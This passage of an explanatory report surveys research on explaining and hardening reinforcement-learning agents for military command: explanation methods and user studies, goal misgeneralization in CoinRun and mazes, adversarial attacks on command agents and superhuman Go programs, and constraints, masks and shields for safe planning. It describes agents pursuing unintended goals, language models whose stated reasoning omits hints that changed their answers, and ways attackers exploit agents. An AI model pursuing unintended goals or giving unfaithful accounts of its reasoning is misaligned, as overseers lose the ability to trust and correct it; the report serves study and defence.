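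Random actions don't represent some mistakes well. If the simulator had the wrong depth for the ford, an agent trained in it would make the same error every time, and a margin measured in that simulator would contain the error too. The method can't identify which orders are bad, only where a bad order would do serious harm.

### Copying the policy into a table, tree or rules

All the methods described so far explain particular decisions. To learn how the agent behaves in general, one can try to copy the policy into a form that people can read.

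For a very small problem, the copy can be complete. Suppose an agent fires one of seven weapons at a time until a target has taken enough damage, and its only input is the damage still required, from 0 to 50. Feeding all 51 values into the network and recording its estimate for each weapon gives a table of 357 numbers. An officer could check in a few minutes that the agent picks light weapons for small amounts and heavy ones for large amounts, and would easily notice if it chose the heaviest weapon to inflict the last point of damage. The network is still useful for learning, because what it learns about 30 points of damage also improves its estimate for 31.

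The table shows every choice the agent would make, but not why. Such a table is also impractical for larger problems. The later TigerClaw agents received 287 numbers, so their table would need about 10⁸⁶ rows even if each number had only two possible values.

A decision tree is shorter because it covers many situations with one branch. To make one, researchers run the agent in thousands of situations, record each choice and fit a tree that reproduces as many choices as possible. For the river crossing, it might be:

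- If no anti-tank team covers the bridge, use the bridge.
- If a team covers the bridge and the ford is firm, use the ford.
- If a team covers the bridge and the ford is soft, use the bridge.

Headquarters staff would probably argue about the last branch, which is easier to find in the tree than among two million weights. EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization* describes a similar approach in an air combat project, whose partners extracted decision trees from neural networks that plan routes for several agents.

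In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) approximate an agent's policy with logical rules. People first supply the terms the rules may use, such as "the bridge is covered". A program then searches for rules that fit the agent's recorded decisions. The researchers measure how often the rules match the agent's behavior for each action separately. For example, a set of rules might predict almost every attack but few retreats.

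The rules can describe the policy only in the terms people supplied. If no term covered distance from the edge of the map, no rule could include it, even if the agent had learned to stay near the edge because the simulator's enemy never looked there. A short tree is easy to read but misses exceptions, while a tree that captures them all may be as hard to follow as the network it copies. A developer could avoid any mismatch between the tree and the network by letting the tree give the orders, but would have to accept whatever performance was lost in copying.

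### Explanations in military simulations

Möbius and colleagues made the orders themselves readable. Their first agent chose from 58,000 actions at each step. They replaced this list with sentences of up to eight words from a vocabulary of 125, so the agent could, for example, order two named companies to attack a particular enemy from the left. The program blocks words that make no sense at that point, such as the name of a destroyed unit.

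The new agent reached its early training goals with about 38 per cent as many samples as the old one. The researchers warn against a full comparison, because hand-written scripts now handled tasks that the old agent had to learn. Möbius and colleagues gave their later agent a much smaller vocabulary after finding that many unused words made training very slow. An operator can read each order, judge it and overrule it before the units act.

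An order in plain language tells a commander what the agent has decided but not why. "Attack from the left" could result from cover on the left, a weak enemy flank or a fault in the simulator. Möbius and colleagues say their work makes the agent's decisions easier to understand, but they report no test with users. Better evidence comes from their dashboard, which runs a battle thousands of times and maps where fighting is likely. Using it, the researchers saw that a half-trained agent mostly attacked head-on, while the final one had learned to attack from the north or south. They also found behaviour they had not noticed before and weaknesses in the simulation.

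In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) reviewed explanation methods for groups of agents and adapted several of them to simulated air combat. They aimed to connect the agents' tactics with reasoning that people could follow, both for planning and for training military personnel. According to SUPSI, a Swiss university of applied sciences, the system's decisions are harder to interpret because it manages a whole fleet of aircraft rather than a single one. Selmonaj and colleagues gained insights into how their models behaved, but user studies are needed to find out whether a pilot or a planner would gain the same insights from the output.

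*MIXTAPE* combines several methods in one program. The US software company Kitware developed it with Penn State University under an Army research contract, mainly for agents that fight in StarCraft II. Users can replay battles beside a chart of the separate rewards and see, for example, when an agent stops advancing on its objective in order to fight. Another view represents the policy as a state machine, a diagram of situations with arrows showing what moves the agent from one to the next. A third groups the agents by the activity inside their networks, to show when they coordinate.

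Kitware found the state machines particularly useful for understanding failures and spotting departures from expected behaviour. The grouping is harder to interpret, since two networks may show similar activity because their units are cooperating or because both have seen the same enemy. Kitware's design includes controlled user studies of performance, usability and whether people trust the agent to the right degree, but its account includes no results from them.

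### What people learn from explanations

Anderson and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who are not AI experts. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University and excluded computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most had experience with strategy games. Participants watched an agent that had to attack one of four areas of a map at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game and the score. The other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both.

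At each point, the participants predicted the agent's target. They then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 experiments). Reward bars had a clear effect when the researchers compared everyone who saw them with everyone who did not. The effect of saliency maps was weaker and could have been due to chance.

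The bars also helped some participants find a fault in the agent's estimates. These included penalties for hitting friendly units even when the agent was attacking enemies. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked friendly units at random while exploring, and its estimates allowed for more such attacks. The random attacks stopped after training, but the estimates stayed the same. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all had seen the reward bars.

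No group, however, became steadily better at predicting the agent's choices over the 14 decisions. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. At three decision points, participants with both explanations were the least accurate and those with none were the most accurate. Some participants complained of confusion, and the group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

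This is discouraging for a headquarters, because a commander would most want to predict the unexpected orders. But the test was hard, because participants had to predict each decision before seeing its explanation, using what they had learned from earlier explanations. A staff officer reviewing a plan would have the plan and its explanation together.

An earlier Pac-Man experiment, reported in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), also found little benefit for prediction. People could match saliency maps to the right scenes in the game, but the maps helped them predict the agent's moves no more than plain screenshots did. Without the screenshot group, the researchers could have credited the maps for predictions that people had made from the game itself.

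Users' confidence is a poor substitute for such tests. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out which goal an agent was pursuing. With an explanation method called DSE, people who felt more confident were more often right, but with another, OAD, they were more often wrong. A commander whose officers used OAD would therefore be misled by trusting the most confident of them.

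Satisfaction can be equally uninformative. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an agent, saw how its behaviour changed and decided whether to let it act for them. Some saw the change on the board where they had given the feedback, some on a random board, and some on a board chosen to make the difference obvious. Average satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups (4.98, 4.61 and 4.90 respectively). Yet people shown the obvious contrasts delegated most often, and were the only group whose trusted agents scored significantly higher than their rejected ones. Those shown the original board felt most strongly that they understood the effect of their feedback, but they were no better at judging when to delegate.

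*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a similar split in a small comparison. People who could search for specific behaviours felt more in control and more satisfied than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS summaries. But four of the five people in the HIGHLIGHTS group correctly guessed what triggered the agent's behaviour, compared with two of the eight who could search. They guessed after watching only two videos, so the result may reflect differences between the people in each group more than differences between the tools.

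Some recent results are more favourable. *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026) tested explanations on 26 people from industry and science. The explanations included saliency maps, charts of what the agent would do in different positions, and rules showing whether it was following its route or avoiding another aircraft. Understanding improved by 19 to 61 per cent, depending on the task, while trust rose by only 0.22 on a five-point scale. This is healthier than a large rise in trust with little gain in understanding. Air traffic control is also closer to the work of a headquarters than Pac-Man is, although it does not involve opponents who try to deceive.

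Other studies still rely on people's ratings of their own understanding. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports average ratings of 4.63 for how well its explanations of single decisions helped people understand the agents, and 4.50 for satisfaction. All its published averages are consistent with a group of only eight people. Participants also rated whether they felt able to anticipate the agents' next moves, but this rating doesn't show whether they could.

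Researchers can measure whether an explanation helps people understand an agent separately from how they feel about it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) had 29 people predict an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) measured whether people recognised the cause of a failure separately from their satisfaction, trust and mental effort. On the evidence so far, explanations can help people describe an agent and find its faults, but they improve predictions much less reliably. People's confidence afterwards is a poor guide to whether an explanation has worked.

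### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Suppose a school stands near the bridge in the river example, and a staff officer says the agent chose the ford to protect the school. This explanation sounds responsible but is not faithful, because the agent has no information about schools.

User studies can miss this kind of error, because people may understand and like a false explanation. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change the supposed cause and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. If the school mattered, removing it should make the company more likely to use the bridge. If the anti-tank team matters because it threatens the bridge, moving it to the ford should send the company over the bridge. If the company still uses the ford, the explanation is wrong, even if a saliency map highlights the team.

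Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, applied this kind of test to three types of saliency map for agents that play Atari games. They found that researchers often drew subjective conclusions from the maps or made claims that no observation could disprove. They turned such claims into predictions about what would happen if the game changed, and concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting explanations than for establishing them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described most work with these maps as exploratory. It cites one systematic study in which the attention of game-playing agents grew more like that of human players as the agents improved. A map that looks human is more persuasive, but it does not prove that the agent acts for human reasons.

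Other methods need different checks. Reward bars are faithful when the agent chooses by adding them up, as it did in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues. The bars that predicted accidental attacks on friends accurately showed the agent's calculation, even though the prediction was wrong. Comparing the predicted points with those earned in many simulated battles would expose such errors. For a tree or set of rules that copies the agent, researchers can count how often the two agree in situations that were not used to build the copy. A copy that agrees in 940 of 1,000 cases is still useless for planning a night attack if the other 60 include most of the night attacks.

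Language models make the problem harder because they write so well. Kitware has experimented with a model that describes an agent's behaviour from video of the game, and may use such models to draft reviews of battles. A model given only the video can describe the tanks waiting but has to guess why. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* directly tests whether participants can identify invented content and whether it makes their predictions worse.

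When a language model plans the battle itself, as COA-GPT does, researchers can test its written reasons by adding a hint to a question. They then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasons mention the hint. When Anthropic researchers did this with reasoning models in 2025, the reasoning usually left out hints that had changed the answer. A headquarters could run a similar test by adding a note that the brigade commander prefers the northern route. If the plan moves north but the reasons mention only the terrain, the staff will know the reasons are incomplete.

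## Behaviour in new conditions and under deception

A staff that understood every order an agent gave in training could still be surprised by its orders in the next battle. Training raises the agent's average score over the battles in its simulator but does not optimise its behaviour in any others. An order given in an unfamiliar situation looks the same on the screen whether it is good or bad.

Suppose the tank company from the river example has trained on thousands of simulated crossings and now has to cross a real river. It could fail for very different reasons:

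- The ford is soft after rain, and the simulator had no rain. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use.
- In every training battle the objective lay beyond the ford, so the agent learned to head for the ford. When the commander moves the objective, the company crosses skilfully and ends up in the wrong place.
- The enemy knows how the agent reacts to anti-tank teams, puts a dummy team at the bridge and mines the ford.

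A better weather model might prevent the error at the soft ford, but it wouldn't change the system's habit of heading for the ford. An enemy can also look for a new way to trick the system after every improvement.

### From the simulator to the battlefield

Researchers call the mismatch between a simulator and the world the sim-to-real gap. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides it according to the parts of an RL problem. In command, the parts might look like this:

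| Part | In the simulator | On the battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Exact positions and strengths | Late, missing or wrong reports |
| Action | Units obey at once | Orders arrive late or units misread them |
| Transition | Estimated damage, scripted enemy | Weapons and enemies behave differently |
| Reward | Points for crossing and destroying | A purpose that may change during the battle |

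*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that an agent trained to protect computer networks may learn from quirks of its simulator, do very well there and then behave poorly and unpredictably in the real world. The tanks that drove across impassable ground in StarCraft II were an obvious case of learning from such quirks. The paper also finds that the gap between simulated and real performance depends heavily on how realistically the simulated attackers and ordinary users behave, so TigerClaw's scripted red force is a drawback.

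The TigerClaw experiments took place only in a simulator, so they do not measure how much of the agents' skill would carry over outside it. Changing the conditions within a simulator gives a rough idea. *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, includes an experiment in which a policy trained only on the F-16 flew five aircraft in 960 battles each against a fixed, rule-based opponent. The policy won 53 per cent of its battles in the F-16, 47 in the F-15, 32 in the F-4N and 22 in the F/A-18. It won 80 per cent in the F-22, presumably because the F-22 is a much better aircraft.

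In that experiment the policy chooses the tactics and a separate controller flies the aircraft. The policy won 45.5 per cent of its battles in the four unfamiliar aircraft when the controller had the right settings, but only 13.2 per cent when it kept the F-16's settings. The policy was the same in both cases, so the drop came from how the aircraft carried out its decisions. A ground plan could fail in the same way if units moved more slowly than their simulated versions. Only totals are available from the experiment, and another training run might have given somewhat different figures.

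Even an accurate simulator goes out of date as equipment wears out and missions change. *Position* (2026) argues that agents should therefore keep learning after deployment. In a headquarters, however, a policy that kept learning would no longer be the one that testers examined, and an enemy could try to influence what it learned.

### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

AGAMOTTO's reward table rewarded the wrong thing from the start, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

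Their best-known case is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same points in training, so the researchers could not tell from the score which of the two the agent had learned to do.

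In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward function does not specify whether the agent should pursue the colour or the shape. A third agent, trained in mazes where keys were scarce, earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

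TigerClaw contains the same kind of ambiguity. Its blue force always attacks across the same riverbed, so an agent can score well by learning to go to the far bank, whether or not it has learned to look for the enemy. A single battle with the red force on the near bank might show which it has learned, but more runs of the original scenario cannot.

### Corrupted reports

Dabholkar and colleagues, from Purdue University and the Army Research Laboratory, tested how agents perform when an attacker slightly alters the information they receive. The attack leaves the battle unchanged, but the agent gives orders based on false information. They tested an A3C agent and a PPO agent both in TigerClaw and on the defensive Fort Irwin map, with 100 battles for each condition.

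In most cases, even very small alterations sharply reduced the median reward, and larger ones reduced it further, but by less and less. In TigerClaw, blue units often moved back and forth around one spot or went to parts of the map that held no enemy. The blue aviation units, which were crucial to winning, strayed off course. With the PPO agent in command, they ended the battle with about 2 per cent of their health on average, while red aviation kept 77 per cent.

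At Fort Irwin, the agent had learned to go after the advancing red force. Under attack, it withdrew its units towards the bottom of the map. The two sides hardly met, so blue losses rose only slightly, but far more of the red force survived. A staff that monitored only its own casualties might not have noticed the problem.

The exception was the weaker of the two TigerClaw agents, trained with A3C, which the alterations hardly affected. To test whether the training method explained this, the researchers trained another PPO agent only until it scored about as well as the A3C agent. This new agent resisted the attack to a similar degree, which suggests that the amount of learning mattered more than the method.

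Dabholkar and colleagues' explanation is that the less-trained networks are "flat", meaning that a wide range of similar inputs leads to the same order, so a small alteration rarely changes it. They leave the link between training quality and robustness to future work. If they are right, this resistance is of little use to a commander, because it comes from giving much the same orders whatever the enemy does.

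The study assumed an attacker with full access to the agent's network and the ability to change its incoming data during the battle, and the agents had no protection. To mount such an attack, an enemy would need a stolen or captured copy of the agent and a way into the headquarters' systems. The results therefore show how fragile an undefended agent can be at worst, but give little indication of how often an enemy could manage this. The researchers also did not measure how much reward the agents lost to ordinary, accidental errors in reports.

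The weakness also appears outside StarCraft II. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) reports that a controller which excelled with clean sensor data lost nearly all its advantage in four tests with deliberately misleading readings. The wind farm then produced about as much power as it would have without any steering.

### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

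An enemy may be able to exploit the agent without tampering with its data, by acting in ways that the agent handles badly even when the reports it receives are accurate. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where the leading programs have been far stronger than people for years.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned mainly by playing against itself. The most effective opponent lets KataGo form a ring of stones and then surrounds it, and KataGo fails to recognise that the ring is in danger. This opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, but it is a poor player. Scientific American quotes Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, as saying that they had beaten such opponents themselves fairly easily. One member of the team also learned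 the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to defeat several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, adding hand-made positions containing such rings to its training. For the second, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then retraining the attacker. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness.

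Researchers judged each defence by training new attackers against the finished program. The table shows how often these attackers won. Search steps measure how far the program looks ahead before each move, and 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
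| Nine rounds, attacker trained from an early version | 512 | 81% |
| Same attacker, more search by the program | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker from the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. With a modest amount of search, it soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker it had just trained against, and new attackers took more computing to train. But the attacker that won 81 per cent of its games still needed less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defended program. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original ring, with differences that would hardly trouble a human player, so KataGo had learned to answer particular examples but not the general idea behind them.

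Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes these weaknesses, because a program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may never explore the positions in which both would make mistakes. *Beyond the Board*, their summary of the work, makes the same suggestion but says the cause may instead lie in the game itself. They also propose several untested remedies, such as training against a much larger collection of attacks, or updating a program while attackers are trying to learn its weaknesses.

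The problem seems to persist in 2026. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the champion Ke Jie as saying that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing chaotic moves that look weak. His account is anecdotal, but it agrees with the research. The programs remain well ahead in ordinary play. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July, but according to now財經's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), he had a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

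### What carries over to command

The Go attackers had advantages that an enemy would lack. They could play against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked and check what it would do in any position. An army cannot fight the same battle thousands of times to discover how its opponent's software reacts. No one could overrule KataGo's moves, while a staff officer might well notice that a force was walking into an encirclement.

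Secrecy would help, but perhaps less than a defence ministry might hope. The original attacker had never trained against the vision transformer program, yet it won 2.5 per cent of its games against that program when the program used 512 search steps. That share is small, but amateurs can beat the attacker, so it should not win any games at that level. If two armies trained agents in similar simulators by similar methods, each might find some of the weaknesses in the other's agents by studying its own. Once software has found a weakness, people may be able to exploit it without that software.

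In other respects Go is the easier case. Its rules are fixed, both players see the whole board and an attacker can only make legal moves. It also has no false reports, whereas RAND rated noise and deception as a major difficulty in Army planning. A learned commander is unlikely to be harder to trick than KataGo, which had far more practice at a much cleaner problem. But human commanders also fall for feints and decoys, so the useful test would compare an agent with an experienced staff facing the same deception, which none of these studies did.

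### Agents that face changed opponents

An opponent can cause problems for an agent by fighting in a way the agent has not encountered, even if the opponent is not looking for a weakness. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), agents that trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty reached a high win rate. The paper attributes this mainly to overfitting, meaning that the agents had adapted too closely to one strategy. A training curve that levels off near the top, as in many of the military experiments, is therefore weak evidence of general skill.

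Results of matches between agents can also be misleading. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs that play the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The researchers trained that opponent only once for each defence, so the exact gap is uncertain. Someone choosing between two agents by their tournament results could still unknowingly pick the more exploitable one.

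A learned policy can also fail when its partner behaves differently from those it trained with. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a policy that scored 240 points when paired with a copy of itself. The policy relied on both moving clockwise around each other, and its score fell to 4.6 with a partner that made the equally sensible choice of moving anticlockwise. A learned commander would have to work with human units and perhaps with an ally's software, whose behaviour could differ from that of its training partners in similarly small ways.

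*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to test for this more systematically. Its opponents vary in whether they shoot, how they choose whom to attack, how persistent they are, how they move and how far away they start. This gives 189 combinations, and the agents train on some and are tested on others. A test opponent may differ from a familiar one in only one respect, so a good result would show that an agent copes with new combinations of known behaviours, but not that it copes with tactics nobody scripted.

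Training against varied opponents seems to help agents handle new conditions. *StarCraft+* (2025) reports that training against a mixture of eight trained opponents and the game's built-in player could improve how well an agent generalised. Opponents that learn are a harder test, and much of the work has not yet included them. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) reports cooperative tactics that fighter pilots recognised from their own training, but lists adaptive opponents and tests with real hardware as future work.

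### Varied training scenarios

The standard remedy for distribution shift is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator from battle to battle, for instance in its weather, weapon ranges and starting positions, in the hope that real conditions will fall within the range covered. In the *BVR Sim* experiment, training on all five aircraft raised the average win rate from 47 to 55 per cent, although the test then included no unfamiliar aircraft.

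Variation in training can also correct a wrongly learned goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

The variation in training has to include cases that separate the right goal from the wrong one, and these must not be too rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the objective is somewhere unusual in one training battle out of 1,000. An agent that always goes to the usual place loses at most 0.001 points on average. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average may well produce this agent. In a real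 campaign where the objective is nearly always somewhere else, the same agent could lose almost all the available points.

Their alternative is to look at regret, the difference between the best score anyone could get in a scenario and the score the agent gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the scenario, V is the expected return, π is the agent's policy and π′ is any possible policy. A second program searches for scenarios with high regret and trains the agent on them. In the unusual battle above, the agent's regret could be as high as 1, so the program would keep choosing that battle until the agent learned to follow the objective.

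The researchers tested this in three maze games. With ordinary random variation, the agents needed the telling cases in about 10 per cent of the training mazes in two of the games, and about 1 per cent in the third. The best regret-based method worked in all three games with as few as one telling case in 100,000 mazes. But it needed the highest possible score for every maze, which a short calculation can provide. Nobody can calculate the best possible result of a brigade attack. When the method instead estimated the highest score from the agent's own past scores, it did worse than ordinary random variation in the hardest game.

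A designer also has to think of the revealing cases, or at least build a simulator that can produce them. If the scenario file always puts the red force on the far bank, no search will find a case where it is on the near one.

### Training against disturbances

Another approach is to interfere with the agent during training so that it learns to cope. *ASGARD* (2026) applies this to drones whose control commands have been tampered with by an attacker. The system was trained with interference in one control channel, pitch, and then tested with interference in three others. On average, it completed 77 per cent of its missions and crashed in 7 per cent, compared with 49 and 35 per cent for an earlier method, ARMOR. When a different channel was used in training, the system completed about 74 per cent and ARMOR 31 per cent. The paper reports a success rate roughly two to three times ARMOR's, but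 these averages give ratios of 1.6 and 2.4.

This is encouraging because the protection extended to interference the system had not trained on. But keeping a drone on course is a much narrower problem than commanding a battle, and in Go the defences failed when attackers resumed training after the defence was complete. Dabholkar and colleagues recommend this kind of training for command agents but did not try it.

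There is no general method yet for making agents robust to new conditions. *RobustRLlib* (2026) collects 17 algorithms for this purpose, mainly for use in robotics, and observes that many existing approaches suit a particular task and source of mismatch between training and deployment. A command agent would face several sources of mismatch at once.

### Recognising unfamiliar situations

An agent that cannot handle every situation might still be able to detect when to hand over to a person. One common method is to train several networks on the same battles and compare their outputs. The networks tend to agree on familiar situations, so strong disagreement suggests an unfamiliar one. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) presents a related method for agents that learn by imitation. It detects when conditions have changed too much for the agent to act reliably and then has the agent abstain, with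 a statistical guarantee that does not depend on the size of the change.

Abstaining is not always safe in battle. A company that stops halfway across a river to wait for instructions may be in more danger than one that carries on with a mediocre plan, so a warning is most useful before the units are committed. Warnings also have to be rare enough for a busy staff to take them seriously.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) tested letting an agent ask for help in CoinRun. Help consistently improved the agent's results, but methods that relied on its internal state triggered requests only after it had made mistakes. Further analysis suggested that the network did not represent the coin at all, because going right had always been enough. An agent whose objective has always been beyond the ford may likewise show no sign of doubt when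 the commander moves the objective.

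## Building operational limits into the planner

A headquarters can restrict what an agent may propose even when nobody can explain the agent's choices. For example, a program can reject any route through closed airspace without any information about why the agent chose it.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach in detail with CONCORD, an experimental air-strike planner trained with and without limits in the simulator Command: Modern Operations.

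### What a 5 per cent limit can mean

Bagci and colleagues begin with an invented example. A planner may break a limit in at most 5 per cent of its decisions, and faces two equally likely situations, A and B. A risky plan earns 1 point on average but breaks a limit 60 per cent of the time in either situation. A cautious plan earns 0.8 points and breaks a limit 10 per cent of the time in B but never in A. Deferring the decision earns 0.3 points and breaks no limits.

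| Instruction | Choice in A | Choice in B | Average reward | Worst violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Risky | Risky | 1.00 | 60% |
| At most 5% on average | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| At most 5% in each situation | Cautious | Defer | 0.55 | 0% |
| At most 5% in each, but the cautious plan is unproven | Defer | Defer | 0.30 | 0% |

A limit on the average violation rate permits the cautious plan in every situation, because the average of 0 and 10 per cent is 5 per cent. A commander in situation B would then face a 10 per cent violation rate, twice what the instruction seems to allow.

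The last row can occur because an agent has to estimate the violation rates from trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the cautious plan's violation rate in A is at most 5 per cent, it needs at least 59 trials without a violation. If training penalises or blocks the agent whenever it tries something risky, it may never complete those trials, in which case it defers everywhere and commits no violations.

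### Masks on forbidden orders

The simplest limit is a mask, which gives a forbidden action a probability of practically zero before the agent chooses. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) give the example of four actions that a network scores equally, so each has a 25 per cent chance of being chosen. If the rules forbid one, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, and the other three rise to 33 per cent each. They prove that the agent can still learn correctly with the mask in place.

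They also compared masks with penalties in a small strategy game in which agents gathered resources. On the largest map, an agent that picked a unit at random had a 0.35 per cent chance of picking one it could command. Agents with a mask averaged 40 points on all four maps. Agents that lost points for invalid orders matched this on the smallest map, if the penalty was well chosen, but averaged no more than 1 point on the others.

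*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) identifies one reason learning without masks can fail. When an agent learns to avoid invalid actions in the situations it visits, the change spreads through the network's shared weights and can suppress valid actions in situations it has not visited. An agent penalised for requesting artillery that is out of range might therefore stop requesting artillery even when it is in range.

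When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score fell to 33.5 points on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. The agents had only partly learned the rules, so a headquarters would have to keep using the mask.

Inspectors can read a mask's rule even if they can't read the policy it restricts. But a mask works only for rules that a program can check before the order goes out. A program can check whether a planned route crosses closed airspace, but not whether every aircraft will come back.

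### Limits on expected cost

For uncertain outcomes such as losses, designers can limit how often the agent breaks a rule. The constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a budget to the ordinary RL problem. In CONCORD, a mission has a cost of 1 if it breaks any limit and 0 if it does not. The aim is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected reward of policy π, J_C is its expected cost and d is the budget. Because the cost is either 0 or 1, J_C is the violation rate, and setting d to 0.05 allows violations in up to 5 per cent of missions.

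A common way to solve this is to turn the cost into a penalty with an adjustable multiplier, λ (lambda):

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

During training, the program repeatedly adjusts λ and then improves the policy using the new penalty. It raises λ if the violation rate is above the budget and lowers it if the rate is below. In TigerClaw, designers had to guess how many points to deduct for a lost unit. With an adjustable multiplier, designers choose an acceptable violation rate, and the program adjusts the deduction during training to meet it.

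The two-situation example shows why this can leave one situation too dangerous. With λ at 1, the risky plan is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points in either situation, while the cautious plan is worth 0.8 in A and 0.7 in B, so the agent chooses the cautious plan in both. Deferring in B is better only when λ is above 5, but λ stops rising once the average violation rate falls to 5 per cent, so the rate in B stays at 10 per cent.

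The multiplier λ also tends to overshoot and oscillate, so agents break limits during training, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They reduced the problem by making λ respond to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing, as well as to past violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another way to reduce the oscillation, so the problem remains.

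Designers also have to decide what a safety limit should measure. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing one. Some restrict the average total amount of unsafe behaviour, some the chance of ever entering an unsafe state, and some the amount of unsafe behaviour at every step. Under a rule that allowed an average of one minute per mission in closed airspace, an agent could spend 20 minutes there in one mission out of 20. A 5 per cent limit on the chance of ever entering would also permit this, but a limit at every step could forbid it.

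### Shields that replace unsafe actions

A shield checks the agent's actions during an operation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other lets it choose freely but replaces any unsafe choice. To build either, designers write the safety rule in formal logic and supply a simplified model of how the situation can change. A program then works out which actions could lead to a position with no safe way out. In one of the paper's examples, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. A shield enforcing a fuel limit would similarly have to turn an aircraft back while it still had enough fuel to get home.

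The model has to allow for everything that could really happen. If enemy fighters were faster than in the model, the shield might permit a route from which the aircraft could not escape.

When no risk is acceptable, a shield can guarantee safety without interfering with any policy that is already safe. But almost every action in combat carries some risk, so a shield this strict could block most of them. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that if the limit allows some risk, no shield can both guarantee the limit and avoid interfering with every policy that already meets it.

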